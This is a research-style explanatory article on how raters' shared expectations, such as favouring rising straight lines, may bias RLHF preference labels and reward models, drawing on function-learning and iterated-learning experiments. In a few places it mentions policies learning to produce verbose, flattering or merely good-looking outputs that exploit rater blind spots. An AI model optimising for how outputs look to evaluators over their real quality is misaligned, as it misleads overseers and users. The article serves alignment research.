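# Human raters' inductive biases as a hidden prior in learned preference models

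## How ratings become a reward model, and where a rater's expectations come in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially language models, on people's judgements of their output. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. A second model learns from many such marks to score any answer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that score highly. Developers turned to this method because nobody could write down a formula for a good answer. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF.

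The person who compares answers is a rater, the recorded choice is a preference label, the scoring model is a reward model, and the AI system in training is the policy. Laboratory experiments show that people learn and extend some relations much more readily than others, and rising straight lines most readily of all. A rater who cannot see everything an answer will lead to has to rely on expectations of this kind. If these expectations bias many labels in the same direction, a reward model cannot distinguish the bias from quality using the labels alone. The evidence for the claim about people is strong, but the claim about reward models rests mostly on derivation and indirect measurement.

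### From two answers to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task. They then draw pairs of answers from that model and ask raters which answer in each pair they prefer. Finally, they train the policy on the raters' choices.

Raters use different scales. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that doesn't allow ties. With the eight-point scale, as in other projects, the developers discarded the gradations and kept only which answer won. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the label records only that one was less bad.

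To turn these choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a score $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes none of the predictions. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer on top, which outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

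*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) follows the usual interpretation of the score when it calls the quantity behind the labels the "latent true reward function representing human preferences". The formula allows for error, because the lower-scoring answer sometimes wins, but it treats those cases as noise around a correct score. It has no separate term for a mistake that many raters make in the same direction, so such a mistake changes $r$ itself.

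### From the score to the policy

In the last phase the policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and trains to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy $\pi$'s answer to it, and $\pi_{ref}$ is the fixed starting model. The first term is the average score, and the second is a penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that developers want the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and because an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

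The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the scores can move the policy away from the starting model. Researchers still use this solution; *FestDPO* (2026), for example, derives its training method from it.

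Suppose raters choose A over B 62% of the time, a preference too slight to notice in a handful of labels. The Bradley–Terry formula turns it into a score difference of about 0.5. If $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy favours A over B about 1.6 times as strongly as the starting model did. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so 148 is not a forecast, but it shows why a slight but consistent preference in the labels could matter.

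Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the labels. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and, under the standard conditions, has the same optimal policy as training with a reward model, so bias in the labels can affect the policy with either method.

People supply only some of the labels. In mathematics a program can check which answer is correct, and many developers now have AI models do part of the comparing. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders therefore cannot say how much human raters shape a current system's character.

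### Inductive bias and the prior

The sequence 9, 15, 21 fits more than one rule. The obvious rule is "add six", which makes the next number 27. But 9, 15 and 21 are also the first three odd numbers above 1 that are not prime, and the next of those is 25 (OEIS, *Odd composite numbers*). Both rules fit the three numbers, so anyone who answers 27 has relied on something else to choose between them, called an inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's classic 1980 definition of the term as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples.

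Bayes' rule gives the idea a precise form. Write $h$ for a hypothesis and $d$ for the data:

$$p(h \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid h)\, p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d \mid h')\, p(h')}$$

The prior, $p(h)$, is the probability that a learner gives to a hypothesis before seeing any data. The likelihood, $p(d \mid h)$, is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Their product, scaled so that the results for all hypotheses sum to one, is the posterior, $p(h \mid d)$, the probability that the learner should give to the hypothesis after seeing the data. Suppose someone gives "start at 9 and add six" a prior of 0.99 and "odd composites in order" a prior of 0.01. Both rules produce 9, 15, 21 with certainty, so both likelihoods are 1 and the posteriors are still 0.99 and 0.01. The person's confidence that 27 comes next is therefore due entirely to the prior. If the next number turns out to be 25,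 the likelihood of "add six" drops to zero, and so does its posterior, despite its high prior.

A prior in this sense need not be inborn. In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths includes in it everything that makes a hypothesis plausible to a learner, such as experience in other domains and the limits of working memory. A learner with few examples needs a strong prior, and whether that prior helps depends on how well it suits the learner's world. To illustrate this, Griffiths drew ten noisy points from a quadratic curve, repeated this a hundred times, and fitted each set with a straight line, a quadratic and an eighth-degree polynomial. The straight lines missed the bend. The eighth-degree curves could match almost any set of points, so they varied widely from one sample to the next. The quadratics did best because their built-in assumption matched the source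 of the data. With a hundred points in each set, the quadratic and eighth-degree curves both varied little, and by about the same amount.

This account needs Bayes' rule only as a way to analyze raters' judgments, not as a calculation raters do in their heads. Critics have long objected that people surely do not compute the rule whenever they face an uncertain inference. According to the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, defenders use the rule to work out what a reasoner with given assumptions should conclude, and then to reason backwards from people's conclusions to their assumptions.

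### What a rater cannot see

For some outputs, a rater can see everything needed to judge them. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Unlike a question of fact, this one has no clear right answer, so the rater's preference may be all there is to measure.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether or how it will run. Someone could in theory establish the program's quality, but the rater cannot observe it directly. The rater can see the program's length, comments and tidiness, and how confident the accompanying explanation sounds. Each of these is a cue, a visible feature that the rater uses to estimate something they cannot see. The agenda similarly notes that people who lack an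 expert's knowledge can still judge the expert's trustworthiness from the tone, confidence or crispness of the message.

To use a cue, a rater needs a belief about how it relates to quality. Suppose a rater has read many programs by human colleagues, some with no comments and some with a dozen, and the ones with more comments were generally better. An AI system then submits a program with sixty comments. The rater's experience fits both "the more comments, the better" and "comments help up to a point, after which they are padding", so the rater has to guess which applies. The expectations that decide such guesses are the rater's prior. The rater never learns whether the guess was right, because nobody runs the program or nobody reports the result, and a label that reflects the guess goes into the training set.

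This argument rests on the structure of the task and doesn't show how large the effect is. It suggests that the prior should matter little where raters can check an answer, and most where the output lies outside their experience. Outputs of the second kind are probably becoming more common. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues observe in *Human-AI Complementarity* that as AI systems take on more complex tasks, people find it increasingly hard to verify the outputs and give good feedback.

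### Three biases that look alike in the data

A reward model might give higher scores to longer answers. Lambert lists verbosity among the known hazards of preference data, along with flattery of the user and undue weight on an answer's opening words. Each of these is a symptom that can have quite different causes.

A reward model might favor long answers because raters simply like them. That is a bias in what raters want, and a developer might reasonably decide to respect it. Or raters might want correct answers and believe that length is a sign of correctness. Their aims are then fine, but their prior biases their inference about which answers are good. A third possibility is that raters judged correctness well, but the correct answers in the sample happened to be longer, and the network learned to favor length because that pattern was easier to learn. The bias then comes from the reward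 model itself. Networks have inductive biases just as people do, and Griffiths notes that one can describe these as priors too.

Researchers could in principle tell these causes of a preference for length apart. If raters were shown what happened when someone relied on each answer, those who had used length as a sign of correctness should change their choices, while those who enjoy length should not. If a different kind of network were trained on the same labels, a preference for length that came from the first network might disappear. But the causes mix in practice; for example, someone who has treated length as a mark of care for years may end up liking it for its own sake.

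UK AISI's *Learning Theory* covers how a model's inductive biases shape what it generalises from training, and the cognitive science part of the agenda covers the people who supply the training signal. The cognitive science part lists reasons why those people might introduce systematic error, including both "idiosyncratic priors", which concern inference, and moral blind spots, which concern values.

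### Who has raised the problem

AISI treats this as a design problem. A model that knows more about a task than its raters do produces text, code or actions, and the raters' judgements are used to train it. Other AI systems, also weaker than the model, may help the raters. The aim is to design this process so that the outputs are good and do not merely look good to the raters. AISI's Alignment Project, which published the agenda, began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts total funding at £27 million after the first round of grants.

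The word "idiosyncratic" in the agenda calls for some caution. If each rater's expectations were different, their errors would tend to cancel out, and pooling many raters, one of the remedies the agenda proposes to study, would remove much of the problem. But errors from expectations that nearly all raters share would not cancel out. If nearly all raters favored rising straight lines, that bias would remain after pooling a thousand of them, and their agreement would make them look reliable.

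Cognitive scientists took up the wider question in a workshop at the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. The workshop abstract, *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026), by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, poses four questions, the last of which is what human feedback signals measure. They argue that decades of research on judgement have documented systematic distortions, that the same distortions contaminate the feedback behind production AI systems, and that researchers have rarely applied this literature to how people evaluate open-ended text. *AI alignment is a human problem*, also by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased, context-sensitive judgement and verification that requires more expertise than the supervisor has.

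These texts describe a problem that their writers want others to work on, and they offer little direct evidence about raters' priors. The workshop proposal names three distortions: irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences, an initial number pulls their later estimates toward it, and they tend to stop at the first acceptable option. All three concern how people compare the options in front of them. A different line of experiments, on how people learn functions, addresses what people expect of an option before they compare it and how they extend a pattern past the cases they know.

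## Which relations people learn easily and how they extend them

In a function-learning experiment, a person sees an input, guesses the matching output and then sees the right answer. After many rounds, the experimenter stops showing the right answers and includes some inputs outside the range the person has practised on. The person has to rely on expectations to guess the outputs for those inputs, much like the rater who has never seen more than a dozen comments and is now shown sixty.

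### The task, trial by trial

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, ran a version with 108 Purdue University undergraduates, who were told to learn how the amount of an unknown substance affects people's arousal. On every trial, the computer filled a horizontal bar to show an amount between 0 and 100. The student then filled a second bar to the level of arousal they predicted, from 0 to 250. A third bar then showed the correct level, along with the size of the error and a score out of 100.

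Each student did this 200 times, with inputs between 30 and 70. A third of them learned a straight line, $y = 2.2x + 30$. Another third learned what the researchers call an exponential function, which rises steeply at first and then levels off toward 200. The rest learned a quadratic, $y = 210 - (x-50)^2/12$, an arch that peaks at $x = 50$. The students then did 45 trials without feedback, which the instructions had not mentioned. Fifteen used new inputs within the training range, fifteen used inputs below 30, and fifteen used inputs above 70.

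By the end of training, the average error had fallen to about 2.4 units on the 250-unit scale, whether the students were learning a line, a curve or an arch. On new inputs inside the training range, it was 3.2. The relations differed instead in how fast the students learned them and in how the students extended them beyond that range.

### The order of difficulty

Decades of such experiments agree fairly well on which relations people learn easily, and Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) summarize the order in *A rational model of function learning*. Rising lines are easier than falling lines, and lines are usually easier than curves, though they note a possible exception in a 1991 study by Koh and Meyer. Among curves, those that change direction are harder. Cyclic relations, which go up and down repeatedly, are hardest, but some people learn them. The order also matches people's answers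 when researchers ask them directly how probable each kind of relation is.

Lucas and colleagues give people's average errors from several experiments, most of them from Byun's (1995) doctoral thesis, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*. The average error for a straight line ranges from .10 to .20 across the experiments, so errors can be compared only within an experiment.

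| Experiment | Mean absolute error, by relation |
|---|---|
| Byun, Experiment 1A | line .15; power curve that speeds up .20; power curve that slows down .23; logarithmic .30; logistic (S-shaped) .39 |
| Byun, Experiment 1B | line .20; square root .35 |
| Byun, Experiment 2 | line .18; quadratic .28; cyclic .68 |
| DeLosh and colleagues | line .10; exponential .15; quadratic .24 |

People's errors on the cyclic relation were nearly four times their errors on the line. A relation can also be hard without changing direction. Errors on the S-shaped curve, which never turns back, were 2.6 times those on the line. These figures include slips in setting the response as well as mistakes about the relation.

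None of these rows compares a rising line with a falling one. Most of the adult evidence on that comparison comes from experiments Brehmer published in the 1970s, and there is recent evidence from children. Zhou, Gelpí and colleagues (2025), in *Preschool Children's Learning and Generalization of Continuous Causal Functions*, gave 48 four- and five-year-olds a box that played music for a longer or shorter time depending on the size of the block on top. The children tried five blocks. Then they looked at pairs that included blocks they had not tried and said which block would make the music play longer, or whether both would make it play equally long.

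Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33% correct. The children got about 84% right when bigger blocks played steadily longer (a rising line) and 66% when the duration jumped from short to long at a certain size. They got 31% when bigger blocks played for less time (a falling line) and 18% when middle-sized blocks played longest. Every child learned the rising line first, so some may have carried its rule over to the second machine. Memory also mattered, as the 32 children who correctly remembered how two blocks they had already tried compared got 58% right on the falling line. Still, preschoolers have had little schooling in graphs, so schooling is unlikely to fully explain the bias in adults.

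### Past the last example

DeLosh and colleagues found that almost all students predicted outputs well beyond those they had practised, and in the right direction. But outside the training range they tended to predict too much arousal for the levelling curve and the arch, and too little for the straight line.

The arch shows the pattern most clearly. Of the 36 students who learned it, 29 continued it downward on both sides. Their average predictions at the two ends of the scale were 62.6 and 81.0, while the arch falls to about 10 there. A straight line continued from the edge of the training range would reach between 80 and 96, depending on which training points it passes through. On average, these students knew that arousal falls away from the peak, but they made it fall at a much steadier rate than it does. The averages hide large differences between students, a few of whom reproduced the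 arch almost perfectly.

Straight extension explains both overestimates. The levelling curve and the arch both bend downward, so a straight line continued from the edge of either curve runs above it. Straight extension can't explain the underestimates on the straight line, where it would have been correct. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kwantes and Neal for a more specific tendency to extrapolate toward lines that rise and pass through zero. The students' line had an output of 30 at an input of zero, so this tendency would make their guesses for small inputs too low, as they were.

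It would not make their guesses too low for large inputs. DeLosh and colleagues suggest that students learned the ends of the training range less thoroughly than the middle, and so extrapolated with too shallow a slope. The response bar may also have contributed, because it stopped at 250 and the right answer for the largest input was about 248, which left almost no room to guess too high.

Psychologists disagree about why people extend relations in straight lines. DeLosh and colleagues compared four models of the learner with students' answers. The two models that learn an explicit formula did not reproduce the students' pattern of errors, and a model that only associates inputs with outputs barely left the range of practised answers. The best fit was a combined model, in which the learner recalls the most similar example, takes the slope between that example's neighbours, and follows that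 slope to the new input. On this account, straight extensions result from how people construct an answer, not necessarily from a belief that linear relations are common. Lucas and colleagues instead treat the same behaviour as a prior over functions. Either mechanism would be an inductive bias in the sense used for raters, but the two suggest different remedies. If people build their answers from remembered neighbours, better examples near the edge of their experience should help even if their general beliefs stay the same.

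Some people extrapolate only partly or not at all. Of the students who learned the arch, five continued it only at the low end, and two stayed at outputs they had already practised. *Function estimation*, which reviews this literature, treats the difference as a stable trait that also predicts whether someone categorises objects by a rule or by remembered examples. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (2025), which used a V-shaped relation, found that the trait does not depend on working memory. A pool of raters probably contains both kinds of people, and those who rely on remembered examples would add less to the straight-line bias.

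### Growth that speeds up

When a curve bends upward, extending it in a straight line gives predictions that are too low. Suppose a count doubles every week and the last four values are 100, 200, 400 and 800. Three weeks later it will be 6,400, but someone who keeps adding the last increase of 400 will expect 2,000.

People underestimated exponential growth even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it was in the news every day. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports a study from that period in which 122 people each saw 20 graphs and predicted how the growth would continue. Across the 2,360 predictions analyzed, people severely underestimated the growth, especially when the graph had a linear axis and showed a more advanced stage of an epidemic. When the axis was logarithmic, which makes steady exponential growth appear as a straight line, predictions were close to correct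 in at least some conditions. The growth was the same on both kinds of graph, so part of the difficulty must come from the shape people see.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people grossly underestimated exponential growth whether they saw numbers or graphs. Only about a quarter of those who saw numerical series met the statistical standard for a correct extrapolation. Showing the information as a decreasing series reduced the error considerably. *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?*, a post on an economics blog, quotes a *Journal of Economic Psychology* experiment in which people estimated the cumulative effect of annual economic growth. The right answer was 238.64%, and about nine in ten participants guessed too low.

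If raters extend their experience in the same way, they should overrate outputs with a lot of a feature whose benefits level off, and underrate outputs with a lot of a feature whose benefits accelerate. No experiment described here tested this with raters.

### Curves that people can extend

The preference for straight lines has many exceptions. Lucas and colleagues cite Bott and Heit (2004) as evidence that people can extrapolate non-linear relations, including cyclic ones, after enough learning. Gelpi, Saxena and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Heuristics for Active Function Learning*, likewise say that people can learn many kinds of relation from data but are most accurate on linear ones.

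People also extend some curved rules from very little evidence if the rule has a simple description. Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012), in *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, showed people two input bars and trained them on 40 examples that left most combinations of the inputs untested. Most participants worked out the rule, such as taking the larger of the two inputs or their product, and applied it to the new combinations. For the "larger of the two" rule, the average error was .046 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a version where one input was reversed, so that a nearly empty bar meant a high value, the error nearly tripled to .130, although the rule's geometry was the same. The difficulty of a relation therefore depends on whether people already have a way to describe it, as well as on its shape.

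People who seem to have learned a curve may have learned several straight pieces. Lucas and colleagues describe three experiments from 2004 in which Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke trained people on data that a single curve could explain. Many participants answered as though several overlapping straight lines had produced the data. Psychologists call this knowledge partitioning, and people can also partition their knowledge by how a situation is labelled. In an earlier study by Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang, firefighters learned two relations between wind, slope and how fast a fire spreads. They used one for ordinary forest fires and the other for "back burns", which crews light to limit the damage from later fires.

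A rater might expect different things from comments in a beginner's tutorial than from comments in a professional's code. If so, the label on a task could change how the rater judges the same comments, and an average over both kinds of task would describe neither expectation.

Another exception to the linear bias arises when people watch quantities change over time. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* compared models of how people infer which of these quantities affect which others. Models in which each cause pulls its effect toward some level matched people's judgements better than models that assumed linear effects. This surprised the researchers because the linear bias is so well established.

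### Memory and display

In the bar task, each example disappears before the next one arrives. Scatter plots keep all the points in view, and people extend far more complicated patterns with them. The two tasks differ in both format and memory load. *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation* (León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas, 2018) separated the effects of these two factors.

Researchers recruited 322 people online and assigned each to a line, a quadratic or a periodic wave. Some saw bars, some saw a scatter plot whose points stayed on the screen, and some saw a scatter plot whose points vanished after each trial. Everyone went through 40 training points from left to right and then predicted 40 more beyond them. On an axis from 0 to 1, the average error was .10 when the points stayed, .19 when they vanished and .19 with bars. After controlling for whether the data remained visible, the researchers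 found no significant effect of format.

The true line was $y = 0.7x + 0.2$, but people who had to rely on memory tended to continue it along $y = x$, the steeper line through zero that earlier studies had found people to favour. As they forgot the details of the examples, their answers moved toward what they would probably have expected without the examples. Byun had already observed that people similarly fell back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after they had learned the training relation very well.

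Memory load did not fully explain the differences in difficulty. The line was easiest and the wave hardest in all three displays, with average errors of .11 for the line, .14 for the quadratic and .24 for the wave. The researchers' model of a learner who remembers only the last five points did well on the line but underestimated how well people would do on the wave.

Recent experience can also change what people expect. León-Villagrá and Lucas (2019), in *Generalizing Functions in Sparse Domains*, had 99 people practise on three sets of data from the same kind of relation. Each person then saw three new points and chose among six ways to continue them. After practising on falling lines, 53% chose the falling line, and after practising on rising lines, 44% chose the rising one, compared with 17% expected by chance. Of 50 other people who had no practice, 58% chose a periodic wave, 10% chose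 the rising line and nobody chose the falling one. The three points went up and then slightly down, which untrained people may have read as part of a wave. A small hint in the data can therefore override the preference for rising lines, at least when the data stay in view.

### From sliders to texts

The participants in these experiments were students, online workers, preschoolers and firefighters, so the bias does not seem to be peculiar to undergraduates. The larger doubt is whether the results apply to raters, whose task is different. A student in the bar experiment sees one number, learns the right answer within seconds and repeats this 200 times, whereas a rater reads a text with many unmeasured features and may never learn which answer was better.

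Some of these differences should make a rater's prior matter more. Raters receive less feedback, and they judge a new output against outputs they remember, as in the conditions where the examples were no longer visible. They may also not notice how little experience they have. Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions*, asked 47 people how well they could predict a further point on each of 50 scatter plots. Smooth patterns raised people's confidence and noise lowered it, but on average their confidence was almost the same whether a plot had 10 points or 50.

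Other differences make it harder to say what the prior would contain. Experimenters often choose an unfamiliar setting, like the unknown substance, so that participants have no useful knowledge of it. Raters know a lot about programs and essays, and Byun's results suggest that they would use that knowledge when they extrapolate. A programmer who has maintained over-commented code may expect sixty comments to be a bad sign. The general preference for rising lines is most likely to matter where a rater has no such knowledge, and we can't tell from the experiments how often that happens.

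The form of the answer also matters, because someone who sets a bar has to commit to an amount, while a preference label records only which output is better. Suppose each extra comment in a program helps less than the last but still helps. A rater who expects a straight line and a rater who expects diminishing returns would both prefer sixty comments to twelve, all else being equal, so their labels would be identical. Their expectations would matter only if the sixty-comment program were worse in some other way and they had to decide how much the comments were worth. For simple comparisons, then, the most relevant findings are about direction. People find falling relations harder than rising ones, and relations that change direction harder than those that don't. The preschoolers' task is the closest to a rater's in this respect, since they also compared two items and said which had more of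 something.

Even there, the match is incomplete. The students who learned the arch had practised on both sides of its peak, and the preschoolers had heard that middle-sized blocks played longest, so both groups had to remember and continue a turn they had already encountered. A rater whose experience stops at a dozen comments has seen only the rising side and would have to anticipate the turn without an example.

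## How the human prior over functions has been measured

People's difficulty with relations that turn suggests that they consider a turn unlikely before they have seen one. How unlikely they consider it determines how much evidence it would take to change their minds, and psychologists have tried to measure this in four ways. All four use bars, curves and scatter plots, so they provide direct evidence about human learners but not about raters.

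Asking people to state their priors does not work well. *PriorProbe* (2026), which develops a way to measure individual people's priors about facial expressions, notes that stated probabilities are often incoherent. Inferring the prior from behaviour is also difficult, because different combinations of prior and likelihood can produce the same answers. Someone who continues a gentle curve as a straight line may believe that lines are common, or that the bend is measurement noise.

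### Why a chain of learners ends at its prior

Iterated learning began as a model of how languages evolve. The first learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses it to produce new data for the second learner. The second does the same for the third, and so on. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that under certain conditions the hypotheses at the end of a long chain depend only on the learners' prior, not on the data the first learner saw.

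To see why, suppose that some learner in the chain holds each hypothesis $h$ with exactly its prior probability, $p(h)$. This learner produces data $d$ with probability $p(d \mid h)$, so the overall probability of the data, across all hypotheses, is $p(d)$. The next learner works out the posterior, $p(h \mid d)$, and picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to it. The chance that this next learner ends up with $h$ is

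$$\sum_d p(h \mid d)\, p(d) = \sum_d \frac{p(d \mid h)\, p(h)}{p(d)}\, p(d) = p(h) \sum_d p(d \mid h) = p(h)$$

The $p(d)$ terms cancel, and the probabilities of all the data that $h$ could produce add up to one. The next learner therefore also holds each hypothesis with its prior probability, as does every later learner.

This shows that a chain stays at the prior once it is there. It also reaches the prior from any starting point, because each learner's hypothesis depends only on the one before, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. A Markov chain with finitely many states converges to a single distribution if it can reach every state from every other and its returns to a state are not limited to multiples of some number of steps greater than one.

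Suppose, for example, that there are only two hypotheses, a rising line with a prior of 0.8 and a falling line with a prior of 0.2. Each learner passes on one observation, which points to the line that learner chose 90% of the time. The next learner makes the same choice 91% of the time if the previous one chose the rising line, but only 63% of the time if the previous one chose the falling line. A chain that starts with data from the falling line therefore moves toward the rising line. The first learner chooses the rising line with probability 37%, the second with 57%, the third with 68% and the ninth with 80%, which is the prior. More informative data would slow this shift, but the chain would still converge to the prior.

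The proof requires all learners to share the same prior and the same likelihood, two assumptions listed in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which applies the method to AI models. Each learner must also produce data in the way the next learner assumes, and must choose a hypothesis by sampling from the posterior, so that a hypothesis with a 30% posterior probability is chosen 30% of the time.

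The last assumption matters a great deal. If the learners in the example always choose the more probable hypothesis, they follow the single observation, and in the long run the chain spends half its time on each line, although the prior is 80 to 20. But if the observations are right only 75% of the time, the rising line remains more probable, at 57%, even after an observation that points downward, so every learner chooses it. The same prior can thus produce a long-run share of 50% or 100% for the rising line, depending on the quality of the data. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether language models sample or maximize in such chains. For people, *The Human Kernel* (Wilson, Dann and colleagues, 2015) cites several studies in which judgements resembled posterior samples, but this general tendency may not hold for a given task.

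### Nine generations of students

In 2007 Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky ran such chains with 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Each student saw a horizontal bar, set a vertical bar to the height they thought went with it, and then saw the correct height. After 50 such examples they made 50 predictions without feedback, half of them for inputs they had not practised. Those 50 predictions became the next student's training examples, though the students did not know this.

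The researchers formed 32 chains of nine students. Eight chains started from a rising line, eight from a falling line, eight from a U-shaped curve and eight from random pairs of numbers. By the end, 28 of the 32 had settled on a rising line, usually within a few generations. All eight chains that started from a rising line kept it, so the more informative result is that 20 of the other 24 changed to it. Three chains ended on a falling line and one did not settle.

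Eleven chains passed on the falling line at least once, including one that had started from the U-shaped curve and two that had started from random points. Lucas and colleagues also point out that some students in the middle of a chain answered as if the same data contained both a rising and a falling line.

If the theorem's assumptions hold, the end of each chain is one draw from the students' shared prior. Of the 32 chains, 28 ended in rising lines, which suggests that rising lines make up about 88% of the prior. With so few draws, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The experimenters said they would need much more data to confirm that the chains had reached their long-run distribution, or to map it in detail.

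It is also unclear what the chains measured. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* suggests two reasons the chains could end in a rising line. A rising line may be easier to remember, so it gets passed from one student to the next when other patterns are lost. Or students may forget the examples and guess a rising line. The display could encourage this guess, because a student who remembers nothing and responds to longer bars with taller ones will produce a rising line.

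Letting raters look back at earlier examples should shrink the bias if it comes from forgetting, but not if it comes from a belief that one variable usually increases with the other.

### A prior written as four weights

Lucas and colleagues wrote down an explicit prior over functions, calculated what an ideal learner with that prior would do, and compared the results with people's answers in earlier experiments.

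Their model uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, and its kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. A common choice is the radial basis kernel:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \theta_1^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_i - x_j)^2}{\theta_2^2}\right)$$

Here $\theta_1$ sets how much the outputs vary, and $\theta_2$ sets how quickly the correlation between outputs falls as their inputs get farther apart. The correlation is 0.37 for inputs a distance $\theta_2$ apart and 0.02 for inputs twice as far apart. Functions from this kernel are smooth, but the known examples barely constrain their values at distant inputs. With a linear kernel, the examples determine a line that extends to all inputs.

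The model combines four kinds of function, and its prior gives each a weight. The table shows these weights as probabilities. The last column is based on the assumption that the true function belongs to one of the less likely kinds, and that each observation is twice as probable under that kind as under a rising line.

| Kind of function | Weight | Prior probability | Observations needed to overtake the rising line |
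|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 8 | 88% | – |
| Falling line | 1 | 11% | 4 |
| Quadratic | 0.1 | 1.1% | 7 |
| Other smooth curve | 0.01 | 0.1% | 10 |

A quadratic starts out 80 times less likely than a rising line. If each observation favours the quadratic two to one, six observations multiply its odds by 64, which still leaves it slightly less likely than the line. A seventh raises the factor to 128, making the quadratic 1.6 times as likely as the line.

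Seven observations are enough when each favours the quadratic by two to one, but that is strong evidence for a single observation. Where the curve is almost straight, each point might favour the quadratic by only 1.1 to 1, and the learner would need 46 of them. The rater who has never seen more than a dozen comments may have seen only a nearly straight part of the curve.

The exact weights deserve little trust because Lucas and colleagues chose them rather than fitting them to data. They took the 8 to 1 ratio between rising and falling lines from the chains of students, so the model does not independently confirm it. They based the other two weights only on the order of difficulty, which any steeply declining numbers would have matched.

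The model reproduces much of what people do. A version that allowed only straight lines correlated .28 with the average extrapolations of the students who learned the arch in DeLosh and colleagues' experiment. The fullest version, which can also divide the data among several relations, reached .96. But DeLosh and colleagues' own model also reached .96, although its parameters were tuned separately to each relation. In that model, the learner has no explicit prior over functions and follows the slope between remembered examples.

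The order of difficulty is an even weaker test, because a version of the model with only smooth curves and no special weight on lines still matched it better than any earlier model in the comparison. So the fit shows that a strongly linear prior is compatible with people's behaviour, but a weaker one might fit equally well.

When Lucas and colleagues ran their model through the same chains as the students, it also drifted toward rising lines, but more slowly. They suggest that people may prefer rising lines more strongly than the model's weights imply, that people may be readier than the model to dismiss odd points as errors, or that a few students with very strong expectations may have sped up the chains. The model also cannot learn cyclic relations, which some people can, because Lucas and colleagues kept it simple by leaving out the kernel this would require.

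### Kernels learned from people's answers

The four-weight model can only measure biases that its designers thought to include. Wilson and colleagues tried to avoid this limitation by estimating the kernel directly from what people drew.

A kernel describes how outputs at different inputs vary together, so estimating it takes many functions from the same source, not just one. If 40 people extend the same curve, a researcher can check whether those who predict high values at one point also tend to predict high values at another, and repeat this for every pair of points. The resulting table of covariances is an estimate of the kernel behind the predictions. Most earlier studies averaged people's answers first, which removes the information needed for this estimate.

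Wilson and colleagues tested the idea on artificial predictions from a kernel they knew. Their method recovered only the short-range pattern from one set of predictions, but several sets were enough to recover the long-range pattern too, even though the data behind the predictions came from a different kernel.

People recruited online took part in the next experiments. Twenty extended a series of six curves, the last of which repeated the first. Their answers on the repeat varied less and were more accurate, so they had learned something about the family of curves. They still overestimated how strongly distant points were related, which may reflect a prior expectation that patterns persist. In a second series, which combined waves with linear trends, ten people came to expect linear trends as they saw more examples.

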